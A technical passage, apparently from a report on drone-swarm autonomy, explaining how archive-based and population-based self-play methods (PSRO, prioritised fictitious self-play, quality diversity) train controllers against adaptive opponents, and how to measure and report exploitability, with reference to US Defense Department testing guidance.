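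Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, to avoid introducing new problems. A frozen policy also gives an opponent a fixed target and plenty of time to practise. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defended program while attackers are still learning to beat it. For a swarm, each update could introduce new problems, just as the repaired runner became worse against its ordinary opponent. The designers would therefore have to repeat their ordinary tests as well as the search for attacks.

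## Training against archives and populations of opponents

A swarm that trains only against the newest opponent can lose its defence against an older one. The simplest remedy is to store the old opponents and keep training against them.

### Keeping old champions and rare skills

Rosin and Belew proposed the hall of fame in 1997. At the end of each generation, the best policy on each side joins an archive, and later candidates on the other side must play against a sample of the archived policies. A Blue policy that beats the current Red policy but can no longer stop an earlier one therefore loses points.

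Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, used this method to evolve a simulated robot predator and its prey. Each side had 200 neural networks, and each network played ten champions drawn at random from the other side's hall of fame. The number of pairings therefore stays at 2,000 per side in every generation, regardless of the archive's size. But as the archive grows, a network becomes less likely to meet any particular champion, and with 500 stored the chance is 2%.

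Rosin and Belew's competitive fitness sharing protects rare skills. Let $N_r$ be the number of Blue policies that beat Red policy $r$. A Blue policy $b$ then scores

$$F(b) = \sum_{r \text{ beaten by } b} \frac{1}{N_r}.$$

Suppose nine Blue policies stop attacks from the north, east and west, and a tenth stops only attacks from the south. If each win counts as one point, the nine score 3 each and the tenth scores 1, so selection will probably discard the only policy that can defend the south. With sharing, each of the nine scores $3 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac13$ and the tenth still scores 1. Crossover or further mutation may later combine the two skills. But sharing rewards any rare win, including one against a Red that no sensible opponent would use.

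### Fictitious self-play and its prioritised form

In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each side plays a best response to the average of everything the other side has done so far. In a zero-sum game with finitely many tactics, these averages approach an equilibrium, but each side's latest choice may keep changing forever. Fictitious self-play applies this idea to reinforcement learning by training each new network against opponents drawn evenly from an archive.

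Even sampling spends much of the training on opponents that the network already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play draws the difficult ones more often. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, choose opponent $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{\gamma}{N} + (1-\gamma)\frac{(1-w_j)^{\eta}}{\sum_{k}(1-w_k)^{\eta}},$$

where $w_j$ is the learner's current win rate against that opponent and $N$ is the number of opponents. A larger $\eta$ puts more weight on the hardest ones, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the sampling remains even. The table works this out for four opponents, using the study's settings of $\eta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ in the last column.

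| Learner's win rate | Even sampling | Priority alone ($\gamma = 0$) | Mixed ($\gamma = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 68% | 38% |

With priority alone, the learner would rarely meet the two opponents it beats most often and could forget how to beat them. The even part of the formula prevents this.

Prioritised sampling can also bring back disengagement. An opponent that the learner never beats gets the highest weight, yet the learner may learn nothing from losing every time. Weighting by $w(1-w)$ instead would favour evenly matched opponents. *AgilePE* describes its sampling rule inconsistently. In one passage the pursuer concentrates on evaders it already defeats well, and in another the sampling favours opponents that defeat it, so it is hard to attribute the results to either rule.

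### Solving for the mixture

An archive also raises the question of how much weight each stored opponent deserves. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in their study of overfitting, calculates the weights from results. (An oracle here is any method that returns a best response.) For two sides it works as follows:

1. Start with one or more policies on each side.
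2. Play every stored Blue against every stored Red, and record the average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and solve it for a mixture of policies on each side, usually a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new Blue against Red's mixture and a new Red against Blue's, while the stored policies stay frozen.
5. Add both new policies to the archive, fill in the missing cells and return to step 3. Stop when neither side can find an improvement or the budget runs out.

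The three-tactic contest is small enough to work through by hand. For the version in which better equipment helps massing, the table gives the chance that the row's tactic beats the column's.

| | Massing | Screening | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Screening | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Splitting | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both sides start with massing alone, so the first table has one cell and the only mixture is massing. In the first round, the best response is screening, which wins 60% of the time. Each side adds it, and the table grows to four cells. Screening does better than massing against both stored opponents, so the new mixture puts all its weight on screening.

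In the second round, the best response to screening is splitting, which wins 70% of the time. Adding splitting fills in the other five cells. The solution now uses screening half the time, massing a third of the time and splitting a sixth of the time. Every tactic wins exactly half its games against this mixture, so a third round finds no improvement and the algorithm stops.

A search that responded only to the latest opponent would have gone back to massing and kept cycling through the same tactics. Sampling from the archive would also have produced massing at this point, because massing wins 57% of its games against an equal mixture of the three tactics. The archive would need several more copies of massing before screening became the better response.

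Lanctot and colleagues show that some of the simpler methods are special cases of this algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the alternating search, and equal weights give fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give the double oracle method, which planning researchers proposed in 2003. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces a parallel history in co-evolution, where researchers built archives called Nash memories for the same purpose. Jiang's UC-PSRO applies the algorithm to swarms.

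### What convergence requires

The double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game if the table entries and best responses are exact. Each round either adds a missing policy or shows that no policy outside the archive would help. The archive may have to include every policy in the game before the method reaches equilibrium, as it did in the three-tactic contest. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in games where players see only part of the state.

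According to Bighashdel and colleagues, the algorithm converges even without exact best responses if every round has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, but it may need an unlimited number of rounds. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that chance. Suppose training in the second round had produced only a clumsy form of splitting, which won 45% of its games against screening. Without an improvement, the algorithm would have stopped with screening, even though a competent splitting policy beats it 70% of the time. Oliehoek and co-workers call such a stopping point a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium because it shows only that the available computation found nothing better.

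The small game can also be a misleading guide to the full one. In the second round, the new policy trained only against screening. A neural network trained that way would get no practice against massing and might handle it badly. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent. In their laser-tag experiments, training against such mixtures greatly reduced the losses that occurred when players from separate runs met.

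### Archives in drone pursuit

Researchers have recently used these methods to train drones to catch one another. The studies involve at most three drones on a side, but they give a more direct comparison than the swarm studies do between training against an archive of opponents and training against only the latest one.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained one pursuer and one evader with equal capabilities in a simulated room about the size of a bedroom. The pursuer had ten seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the evader. Over 13 generations, each new policy trained against all earlier learned opponents and some handwritten ones. The handwritten evaders hovered or flew in circles or figures of eight, and the handwritten pursuer aimed at the evader's predicted position. The researchers compared prioritised sampling of opponents, even sampling, and training against only the latest opponent,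 running each method three times.

They then tested each method's final policies against those of the other two methods, which the policies had not faced in training. Each run's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader, so a high score required doing well in both roles. Prioritised sampling averaged 0.59, even sampling 0.40 and latest-opponent training 0.27.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the lead of prioritised sampling, because its policies never had to face one another, while policies from the other two methods had to face them. In a separate test, pursuers from all three methods met the same three groups of evaders. Those trained with prioritised sampling still had the highest capture rate, though it was only 0.43.

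Prioritised sampling did worse than even sampling against the evaders on fixed paths, mainly because pursuers trained with it often failed to catch a hovering drone. The three kinds of path, including hovering, shared one entry in the archive. As the pursuer got better at catching the moving drones, the whole entry was sampled less often, so the pursuer also got less practice against the hovering drone. Giving hovering its own entry restored the ability to catch it. An archive can therefore hide a weakness if it groups opponents that need different responses.

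The researchers also flew the policies on two 40-gram quadcopters, without further training. In 42 flights, the pursuer trained with prioritised sampling caught its target in 27 of 31 attempts, and the evader trained the same way escaped in 8 of 11. Each pairing had only two to five flights, too few to rank the methods. The latest-opponent pursuer, for example, caught the evader trained with prioritised sampling in two of three flights. On hardware, a capture counted when the drones' centres came within 15 centimetres of each other, because their guards could touch before the centres came within 10. A motion-capture system supplied both drones' positions.

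*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained three cooperating pursuers against one evader. Each side did half its training against the latest opponent and half against a prioritised sample of older ones. A policy joined the archive only after it did well enough against all the opposing policies already stored there. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 simulated episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader.

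| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against scripted pursuers | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained with an archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65% | 44% | 23% | 4% |
| Latest evader only | 69% | 63% | 51% | 23% |
| Archive of evaders | 88% | 91% | 93% | 88% |

The last column favours the archive-trained pursuers because its evader came from their own training. The third column is more convincing, because the archive-trained pursuers caught an evader they had never faced in 93% of episodes, while the pursuers that had trained with it caught it in 51%. With 10,000 episodes, these rates are precise for the policies tested, but they do not show how much the results would differ after another training run. The evader was confined to the centre of the arena, and the researchers did not test the policies in flight.

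*AgilePE* scores its one-on-one contests by the share of time the pursuer keeps the evader in view. When each side trained only against the other's latest policy, this share rose above 90% in every run because the evader stopped finding ways to escape. Archives prevented this collapse, but prioritised sampling left the evader weaker against a scripted pursuer, which kept it in view 30% of the time after the last round, compared with 5% under even sampling. In some middle rounds, the share under prioritised sampling reached 58%. The learned pursuers improved slightly, from 81% to 88% against a scripted evader. The paper attributes the evader's weakness to specialising against sophisticated opponents. Including scripted opponents in the archive, as Sánchez Roncero and colleagues did, might have prevented it.

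### A wind farm where the archive lost

Quick and colleagues found the opposite with their two wind turbines. Their most robust controller trained against only the latest adversary. In the archive version, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise, sampled evenly.

Training against the archive reduced forgetting for a time. The controllers trained this way performed best in nearly every round when the sensors were accurate or had ordinary levels of noise, but after the eighth round they too lost the ability to use accurate readings. They were also less robust against the strongest adversaries from the other methods.

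A fixed training budget may explain part of this. Every round lasted 250,000 time steps, so once the archive held ten opponents, each provided only about 25,000 steps of practice. Some of that practice was against weak opponents, because the later adversaries in the archive version had become worse at disrupting a standard controller. Prioritised sampling might have helped, but Quick and colleagues did not test it. They warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results. Even so, the study is a reason to test an archive against the simpler method on the same budget before relying on the archive.

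### Rewarding new behaviour

An archive of winners preserves variety only if the search produces some. Gomes and colleagues found that ordinary co-evolution rarely produced variety, even with a hall of fame. In 23 of 30 runs, the predators settled on driving around at full speed until they saw the prey and then chasing it. Only one run produced two other tactics that worked about as well. One was to wait beside a wall and rush at passing prey. The other was to turn on the spot to keep facing the prey and strike when it came near.

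Novelty search looks for such alternatives by rewarding a policy for behaving differently from earlier ones. Gomes and colleagues described each policy's behaviour by four numbers: how long the chase lasted, the average distance between the robots, the policy's average speed and its average distance from the nearest wall. If $x$ is this description and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the most similar ones among the current population and a stored sample, the novelty score is

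$$\rho(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x - x_i\rVert.$$

Selecting for novelty alone wastes effort on behaviour that is unusual but useless. When both sides evolved this way, the best prey escaped in 37% of test games, compared with 50% under ordinary selection. Giving a policy credit for novelty only if its win rate was above its population's median worked better. The best predators and prey were then about as strong as under ordinary selection, and the predators covered much more of the range of effective behaviour (0.70 instead of 0.49, on a scale where 1 is even coverage).

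### Quality diversity on both sides

Quality-diversity search uses its archive to balance novelty and success. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy found in each, called the elite. A new policy enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current elite.

In a contest, however, both a policy's score and its behaviour depend on the opponent. Most earlier studies avoided this problem by fixing one side. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, instead evolve the sides in turn and keep a separate archive for each fixed opponent. Their algorithm, GAME, starts with 100 random Blue policies. It evolves Red for 100,000 games, testing each new Red against one of these Blues and storing up to 25 different elites per opponent.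 It then sorts all the elites into 100 groups by behaviour, and the best Red in each group becomes a fixed opponent for the next generation of Blue.

The main test was a simulated battle with 160 units on each side, including archers, cavalry and healers. Every unit on a side followed the same evolved decision tree and could see only 15 metres on a map 100 metres wide, so each side was a swarm in the strict sense. The researchers passed frames of each battle's video through CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers. They used these numbers to describe the battle instead of choosing behavioural measurements by hand, so battles that looked different received different descriptions.

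The algorithm ran three times, for 20 generations each time. In one run, the share of Red policies that targeted the weakest archers rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of Blue policies that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither behavior became common in the other two runs, so a designer who ran the search only once could easily have missed this attack.

The researchers also tested simplified versions of the algorithm. When each opponent's archive held only one elite, the search almost stopped finding policies that posed new challenges. Replacing the video descriptions with two handpicked numbers, remaining health and battle length, gave less variety and weaker champions. The measure of variety is biased towards the video version because it uses those same descriptions. The champions were compared in matches against each other, which avoids this bias.

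All the battles used one random seed, so a policy could have scored well through lucky timing. The researchers replayed one run's tournament with another seed. Individual scores changed by 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the policies hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96).

### Choosing opponents by the challenge they pose

Two Red policies can look different on video and still call for the same defence. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) therefore tested other ways to choose the opponents for each new generation. Armasuisse Science and Technology, a Swiss defence research centre, funded the study and employs five of the eight researchers.

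They compared four selection methods:

- **Behaviour** is the original method, which groups elites by how their games look.
- **Random** picks elites by chance.
- **Ranking** plays every elite against all the current opponents and notes the order in which those opponents finish. Elites that produce different orders pose different challenges, so the method groups them by order and takes the strongest from each group.
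- **Pareto** uses the same matches but treats the score against each opponent as a separate objective. It prefers elites that no other elite equals or beats on every objective.

The games were Pong, a chase between a fast cat that turns slowly and a slow mouse that turns instantly, and a contest in which two pursuers try to catch two evaders around an obstacle. Each method ran 20 times per game with the same total of 1.5 million matches. The final policies from all the methods then played one another, and the researchers calculated six measures from the results. The table gives the median values for the cat. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win.

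| Measure | What it records | Ranking | Pareto | Behaviour | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of opponents beaten by the best policy | 57% | 53% | 42% | 40% |
| Elo score | Highest place in a rating list that gives more credit for beating strong opponents | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| Robustness | Worst score of the policy with the best worst score | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
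| Coverage | Share of the known kinds of challenge that the set includes | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
| Expertise | Score of the set's best answer to its hardest opponent | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial quality-diversity score | Fewest opponents needed to beat every policy in the set | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking had the highest or joint highest win rate, Elo score, expertise and adversarial quality-diversity score on both sides of all three games. Behaviour did no better overall than random choice. In a typical run, the 50 cats it selected were visibly varied, but a single mouse could beat them all.

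Coverage was a poor predictor of how well a set countered its opponents. In the game with two pursuers and two evaders, random selection had slightly higher coverage than Ranking on both sides, but its sets were worse at countering their opponents.

Robustness and expertise differ only in who chooses first. For a set of Blue policies $B$ and Red opponents $R$, they are

$$\max_{b\in B}\,\min_{r\in R} V(b,r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{r\in R}\,\max_{b\in B} V(b,r).$$

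The first measure requires one policy to face every opponent, while the second allows a different policy for each. With Ranking, the cat scored 0.40 on the first and 0.81 on the second. No single cat beat every mouse in the tournament, but the set contained a cat that did well against each one. A swarm would benefit from such a set only if it could recognise its opponent early enough to switch policies. The tournament also included only mice that these searches had produced, and a mouse trained against the set might still beat every cat in it.

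### What archives cost

The PSRO table grows with the square of the archive. Fifty policies per side make 2,500 cells, or 250,000 runs at 100 runs per cell, and adding one more policy to each side takes another 10,100 runs. The table grows much faster if team members have separate policies. Ten drones with five stored policies each could form almost ten million teams, before counting opponents. Lanctot and colleagues offer a version that estimates the weights during training without the full table, but it loses some accuracy. Prioritised sampling needs only the current policy's results against the archive. In the quadcopter study, measuring these results added about 6% to the simulation budget.

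Choosing opponents by tournament takes more computation. With 50 opponents and up to 20 elites for each, Ranking needs 50,000 matches per generation, a third of its total budget. It reuses only one in twenty of those matches in the next generation. The researchers suspect a smaller tournament would be enough.

Redundant opponents waste training and can distort it. If an archive holds nine near-copies of one Red and a single example of another, uniform sampling selects the first type nine times as often as the second. Prioritised sampling has the same fault, because every copy receives its own weight. FAMOU adds each new champion to its capture-the-flag pool, which could create such copies. A solved mixture avoids the distortion because exact copies share one policy's weight, but each copy still adds a row or column to the table.

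Deleting weak opponents saves computation, but it can remove the only example of a tactic. The hovering drone was an easy target, and pursuers that stopped practising against it lost the ability to catch it. A designer can test the effect of a deletion by training one policy with the opponent and another without it, then playing both against that opponent.

The variety in an archive also depends on how the designer describes behaviour. The four numbers used for the predator and prey do not record whether an approach came from the left or the right. Describing behaviour from video avoids some of the designer's choices, but two attacks would look the same if the vehicles followed the same paths and only their radio messages differed. Grouping opponents by the challenge they pose could separate those attacks if the stored Blue policies performed differently against them. In the battle game,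 every tactic also had to be built from actions the researchers had written in advance.

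## How to measure robustness to an adaptive opponent

Training against an archive can make Blue stronger, but a good record against the archive does not show how Blue would do against a Red built specifically to beat it. To measure that, the designers need a separate test in which they freeze Blue and let a new opponent adapt to it.

### Worst-case score and exploitability

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of all Red policies that the test allows. Blue's worst-case score is its average score against the most damaging of them:

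$$W(b)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V(b,r).$$

The highest worst-case score that any Blue policy or mixture of policies can achieve is called the value of the game, $v^*$. Exploitability is how far Blue falls short of it:

$$E(b)=v^*-W(b).$$

In the evenly matched three-tactic contest, a Blue that always masses wins only 30% of the time against screening. The game's value is 0.5, so this Blue has an exploitability of 0.2. An equal mixture of the three tactics has an exploitability of zero, the lowest possible.

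Researchers also use the word for a pair of policies. Bighashdel and colleagues define a side's regret as the amount it could gain by switching to its best response while the other side stays the same. In a zero-sum game, they note, exploitability often means the sum of the two regrets:

$$\big[\max_{b'}V(b',r)-V(b,r)\big]+\big[V(b,r)-\min_{r'}V(b,r')\big].$$

The two $V(b,r)$ terms cancel, leaving the sum of Blue's exploitability and Red's. The total can therefore be high just because Red is easy to exploit, so a test of Blue should use only Blue's exploitability.

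Nobody can calculate $v^*$ for a realistic swarm. Designers can still compare two Blue policies in the same game, because $v^*$ drops out of the difference:

$$E(A)-E(B)=W(B)-W(A).$$

They do need the worst-case scores, and the best Red that a search finds, $\hat r$, gives only an upper limit on those. The same result therefore gives only a lower limit on exploitability:

$$E(b)\ge v^*-V(b,\hat r).$$

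A weak search leaves $V(b,\hat r)$ high and makes Blue look robust. A team could even improve its swarm's robustness figure by giving the attacker less training. A team can check for this by plotting Red's win rate against the amount of training. If the win rate is still climbing when training ends, the final figure reflects the training budget more than Blue's robustness. A flat curve is better evidence, although the search may be stuck.

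### When new searches reverse a ranking

Suppose designers co-evolve two Blue policies, A and B, each with its own Red population. By the end of training, A loses 10% of its games and B loses 30%. The designers then freeze both policies and search for new Reds to beat each one, using the same method and budget. The new Reds beat A in 60% of games and B in 35%.

The ranking reverses because A and B earned their training scores against different opponents. A's Reds may have stopped improving once A was winning nearly every game, or A may have learnt to exploit a habit they all shared. B's Reds kept finding better attacks, so B lost more often in training but had to learn a sounder defence. Anne and colleagues compare their search methods through a tournament because a side can score well either by being good or by facing poor opponents.

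The designers could have seen the problem earlier by testing each policy against the other's training opponents. The table adds invented results for those games.

| Policy | Losses to A's training Reds | Losses to B's training Reds | Losses to a new Red trained against this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 35% |

B loses less often in every column. The first two columns need no new training, but on their own they would have understated A's losses to the strongest Red.

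Apart from sampling error, the new searches show that some Red beats A at least 60% of the time and some Red beats B at least 35% of the time. They do not prove that B is safer, because a longer search might find a Red that beats B in 70% of games. The case for B is stronger if several searches from different seeds agree. Each new Red should also play both policies, since an attack found against A may be the worst one for B.

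Even with equal budgets, Red may search for weaknesses less effectively against some policies than others, because a policy can be hard to learn to attack without being hard to beat. If Red wins nothing until it gets a whole sequence of moves right, it has little to learn from, and its training may stall while the policy still has a serious weakness.

### A self-play swarm tested with new opponents

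Jiang used new searches of this kind to compare a self-play swarm with one trained against a scripted Red. In the simulation, 25 Blue drones cross a map to reach a defended objective. Red has three fixed air-defence sites, three mobile interceptors and two jammers. Blue succeeds if, within 200 time steps, at least 30% of its original drones are alive and at the objective at the same time. Its reward combines progress towards the objective, survival, Red losses, time taken and exposure to Red's weapons.

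The full method, UC-PSRO, trains Blue and Red populations through policy-space response oracles for eight rounds, with 80 training updates per side in each round. It varies the weights in Blue's reward from game to game, so that a commander could later change the swarm's priorities without retraining it. It also cuts radio links at random during training so that the drones learn to manage without them.

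The comparison swarm trained for 600 updates against a scripted Red, with fixed weights and no random cuts. The two swarms therefore differed in three ways, and a difference in exploitability could not have been attributed to any one of them.

Self-play's early advantage was roughly tenfold, but it came from comparing two swarms that were both avoiding the mission. The drones' observations did not include the objective's location, and the reward penalised them for entering the wide area where Red could detect them. Mission success was exactly zero for every learned method and seed, and Jiang took this as a sign of a faulty design rather than too little training.

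Jiang then added the direction of the objective to the observations, gave partial credit for each drone that arrived, and limited the penalty to the range of Red's weapons. Jiang also lowered the required share of arrivals from 50% to 30%. The advantage disappeared after these corrections. The new Red averaged a reward of +0.24 ± 0.31 against the self-play swarm and −0.39 ± 1.08 against the other swarm.

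These figures, which Jiang calls exploitability gaps, are Red's average reward, $-V(b,\hat r)$. Unlike true exploitability, they can be negative. A result near zero would indicate a robust swarm only if the value of the game were also near zero, and nobody knows that value.

The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 games. The two results differ by 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.25, so the self-play swarm did somewhat worse against its new Red over these games. Jiang treats the results as indistinguishable because both are close to zero. The 0.63 difference does not show which training method is better, because repeated games between the same policies do not measure how much the result would change if either side were retrained from another seed.

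The new Red trained for 80 updates, or at most 128,000 time steps, while Gleave and colleagues trained their humanoid attackers for 20 million. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but Jiang also suspects that the training was too short. Only the three interceptors could learn, and the test did not include a search for better positions for the air-defence sites or the jammers.

The mission results, averaged over five seeds, put the exploitability figures in perspective.

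| Blue policy | Success with no random link cuts | Success with 75% of links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100% | 100% |
| Trained against a scripted Red | 27% | 35% |
| The same, with links cut in training | 35% | 62% |
| The same as row two, with varied reward weights | 0% | 4% |
| Full method | 0% | 1% |

The rule-based controller simply steers towards the objective and away from threats and neighbouring drones. About 85% of its drones survived, roughly the same share as in the learned swarms.

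Low exploitability means little if a swarm always fails. Suppose a completed mission scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0. A swarm that hovers at a safe distance scores 0 against every Red, so no attacker can lower its score. Another swarm might always succeed against a script but succeed only 40% of the time against its worst opponent. Its success rate can drop by 60 percentage points, but it still scores higher than the hovering swarm against every opponent.

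The strict definition of exploitability handles this case correctly. The hovering swarm's worst-case score is zero, so its exploitability equals the full value of the game, the highest possible. Problems arise when a study measures only the drop in performance or uses a reward that gives credit for survival. Jiang's reward gives credit for survival, and it is the only result the study reports for the games against the new Reds. Mission success in those games would have been more informative.

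The rule-based controller's perfect record does not show that it is robust either, because Jiang did not train a new Red against it for this test. It would be the most useful policy to attack, since it is the only one that reliably completes the mission.

### Cross-play tables and average ratings

Cross-play tables, which pair every Blue policy with every Red one, can also help rank the Blue policies. This invented example shows the win rates of two Blue policies, P and Q.

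| Blue policy | Direct attack | Two-sided attack | Decoy attack | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

P has the higher average. Adding two more decoy attackers that behave almost exactly like the first would lower P's average to 0.52 and raise Q's to 0.64, without any change to either policy. Elo ratings have the same weakness, and Li and colleagues distrust any ratings from a limited pool in games where strategies can beat one another in a cycle.

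Weighting the Reds by their equilibrium mixture, the one that is hardest for Blue, deals with the copies. Here Red would use the direct attack half the time, the decoy half the time and the two-sided attack never. The scores are then

$$P:\ \tfrac12(0.9+0.3)=0.6,\qquad Q:\ \tfrac12(0.5+0.7)=0.6.$$

Extra copies of the decoy attack would share its half of the weight, so both scores would stay at 0.6.

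The method generally produces this tie because every policy in Blue's best mixture gets the same score. The average can therefore identify weak policies but cannot rank the useful ones. In this example, Blue's best mixture uses P a quarter of the time and Q the rest, and it wins at least 60% of games against any attack in the table. If the swarm has to commit to one policy, each policy's worst result is a better guide than the average, and Q is the safer choice.

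Equilibrium weights cannot make up for a tactic missing from the table. Without any decoy attackers, Red's best choice would be the two-sided attack, and P would lead 0.8 to 0.6. A small measurement error can also shift the weights sharply if it changes the order of two attacks that are about equally good.

A robustness table should therefore include Reds found by new searches against each Blue. The tester should also replay each row's worst matchup on new seeds, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low.

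### Thirty searches without a win

Suppose that a team runs 30 independent searches against a frozen Blue, and none finds a winning Red. If each search has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all 30 fail is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095.$$

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the next search of this kind has at most about a 10% chance of success. With more searches, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of searches, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 searches.

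A 10% limit on the chance that a single search finds a winning attack is weak protection against an opponent that can keep trying. If the true chance were 9.5%, an opponent that ran 20 more searches would have an 86% chance of finding at least one winning attack.

The calculation applies only to searches that start separately and use the same method, budget and encoding against the same Blue. Thirty policies from one evolving population do not count as 30 searches, because they share ancestors and tend to fail together.

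The result also applies only to the kind of search that was used. Yao and colleagues' first fuzzing tool found no weaknesses in any Olfati-Saber mission, but their second tool found weaknesses in most of them. Running the first tool many more times would have tightened the limit and made the missions seem safe with even less justification.

A planted flaw can show whether a search is able to find flaws at all. The testers make a copy of Blue with a known weakness, such as a gap in its patrol, and run the same 30 searches against the copy. If only three find the gap, the failure of all 30 against the real Blue is poor evidence that Blue is robust. The failure is stronger evidence if 28 find the gap, but only for flaws that are about as easy to find as the planted one.

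### What a test report should state

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. A report needs at least the following:

- **Red's permitted actions and knowledge.** These define the set $\mathcal R$ and therefore what "worst case" means. The report should say which parts of Red could adapt, what Red could observe, and whether it could practise against a copy of Blue's software.
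- **The search method and budget.** Readers need the algorithm, the encoding, the number of simulated games and a curve of Red's results during the search.
- **The seeds.** The report should give the number of separate Red searches and the number of times the designers trained Blue. When Jiang repeated the main comparison with five new seeds, the swarm trained with cut links succeeded in 71% of missions with no random cuts, up from 35% the first time.
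- **The held-out opponents.** The report should say who made them and how often the designers looked at the results. Li and colleagues logged scores against their held-out opponents every 40 rounds, which did no harm because they reported the final round. Had they picked the round with the best held-out score, those opponents would have become part of the selection.
- **New attacks after every repair.** The report should give the results of a new search, with at least the original budget, for each repaired version of Blue.

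The main result could then read like this invented example: "Red controlled five attackers, saw every Blue drone and could practise against a copy of Blue. We ran 30 searches of 50 million steps each. The strongest Red won 35% of 1,000 new games, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Blue completed 92% of missions against ten held-out opponents." Another team could repeat that test, or use a better search to try to find a Red that wins more than 35%.

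### Official guidance in the United States

American policy already requires tests to consider opponents that adapt. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for testing that provides sufficient confidence that these weapons will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The previous version required testing to "ensure" this, and Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also closer to what testing can deliver, because no finite search can ensure that an adaptive opponent will fail. But "sufficient confidence" is not a numerical measure, and how much confidence a test justifies depends on how hard the testers searched for successful countermeasures.

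The directive applies to weapons, so it would not cover a swarm that only does surveillance. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which could make other cases hard to settle.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more detailed rules for operational and live-fire testing of systems that use AI. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. This resembles testing against held-out opponents, except that a fixed set of data cannot react to Blue. Live-fire tests must also include attempts to deceive the AI, corrupt its data or extract information from it. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover most of the learned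 swarm policies in the studies described earlier.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, contains the closest match to an adversarial search. It recommends simulated adversaries, including AI-controlled ones, and repeated tests with varied attacks as testers learn more about the system. It also recommends automated searches for conditions in which performance changes sharply, and red teams that keep attacking the system after it enters service. One limitation it lists is that the assumed adversary may not behave like a real one.

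The guidebook's section on adversarial testing does not recommend that testers report the search budget, the number of independent searches or what Red knew about Blue. Two programmes could therefore follow its advice and produce results that aren't comparable.

The directive also covers changes made after initial operational testing. Testers must check that a change has not weakened critical safety features, and the responsible military organisation must watch for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. These rules do not specifically require a new adversarial search after a repair, so a team might only replay the old attacks. The Go program that trained through nine rounds of attack and repair would have passed that test, but a new attacker could still beat it.
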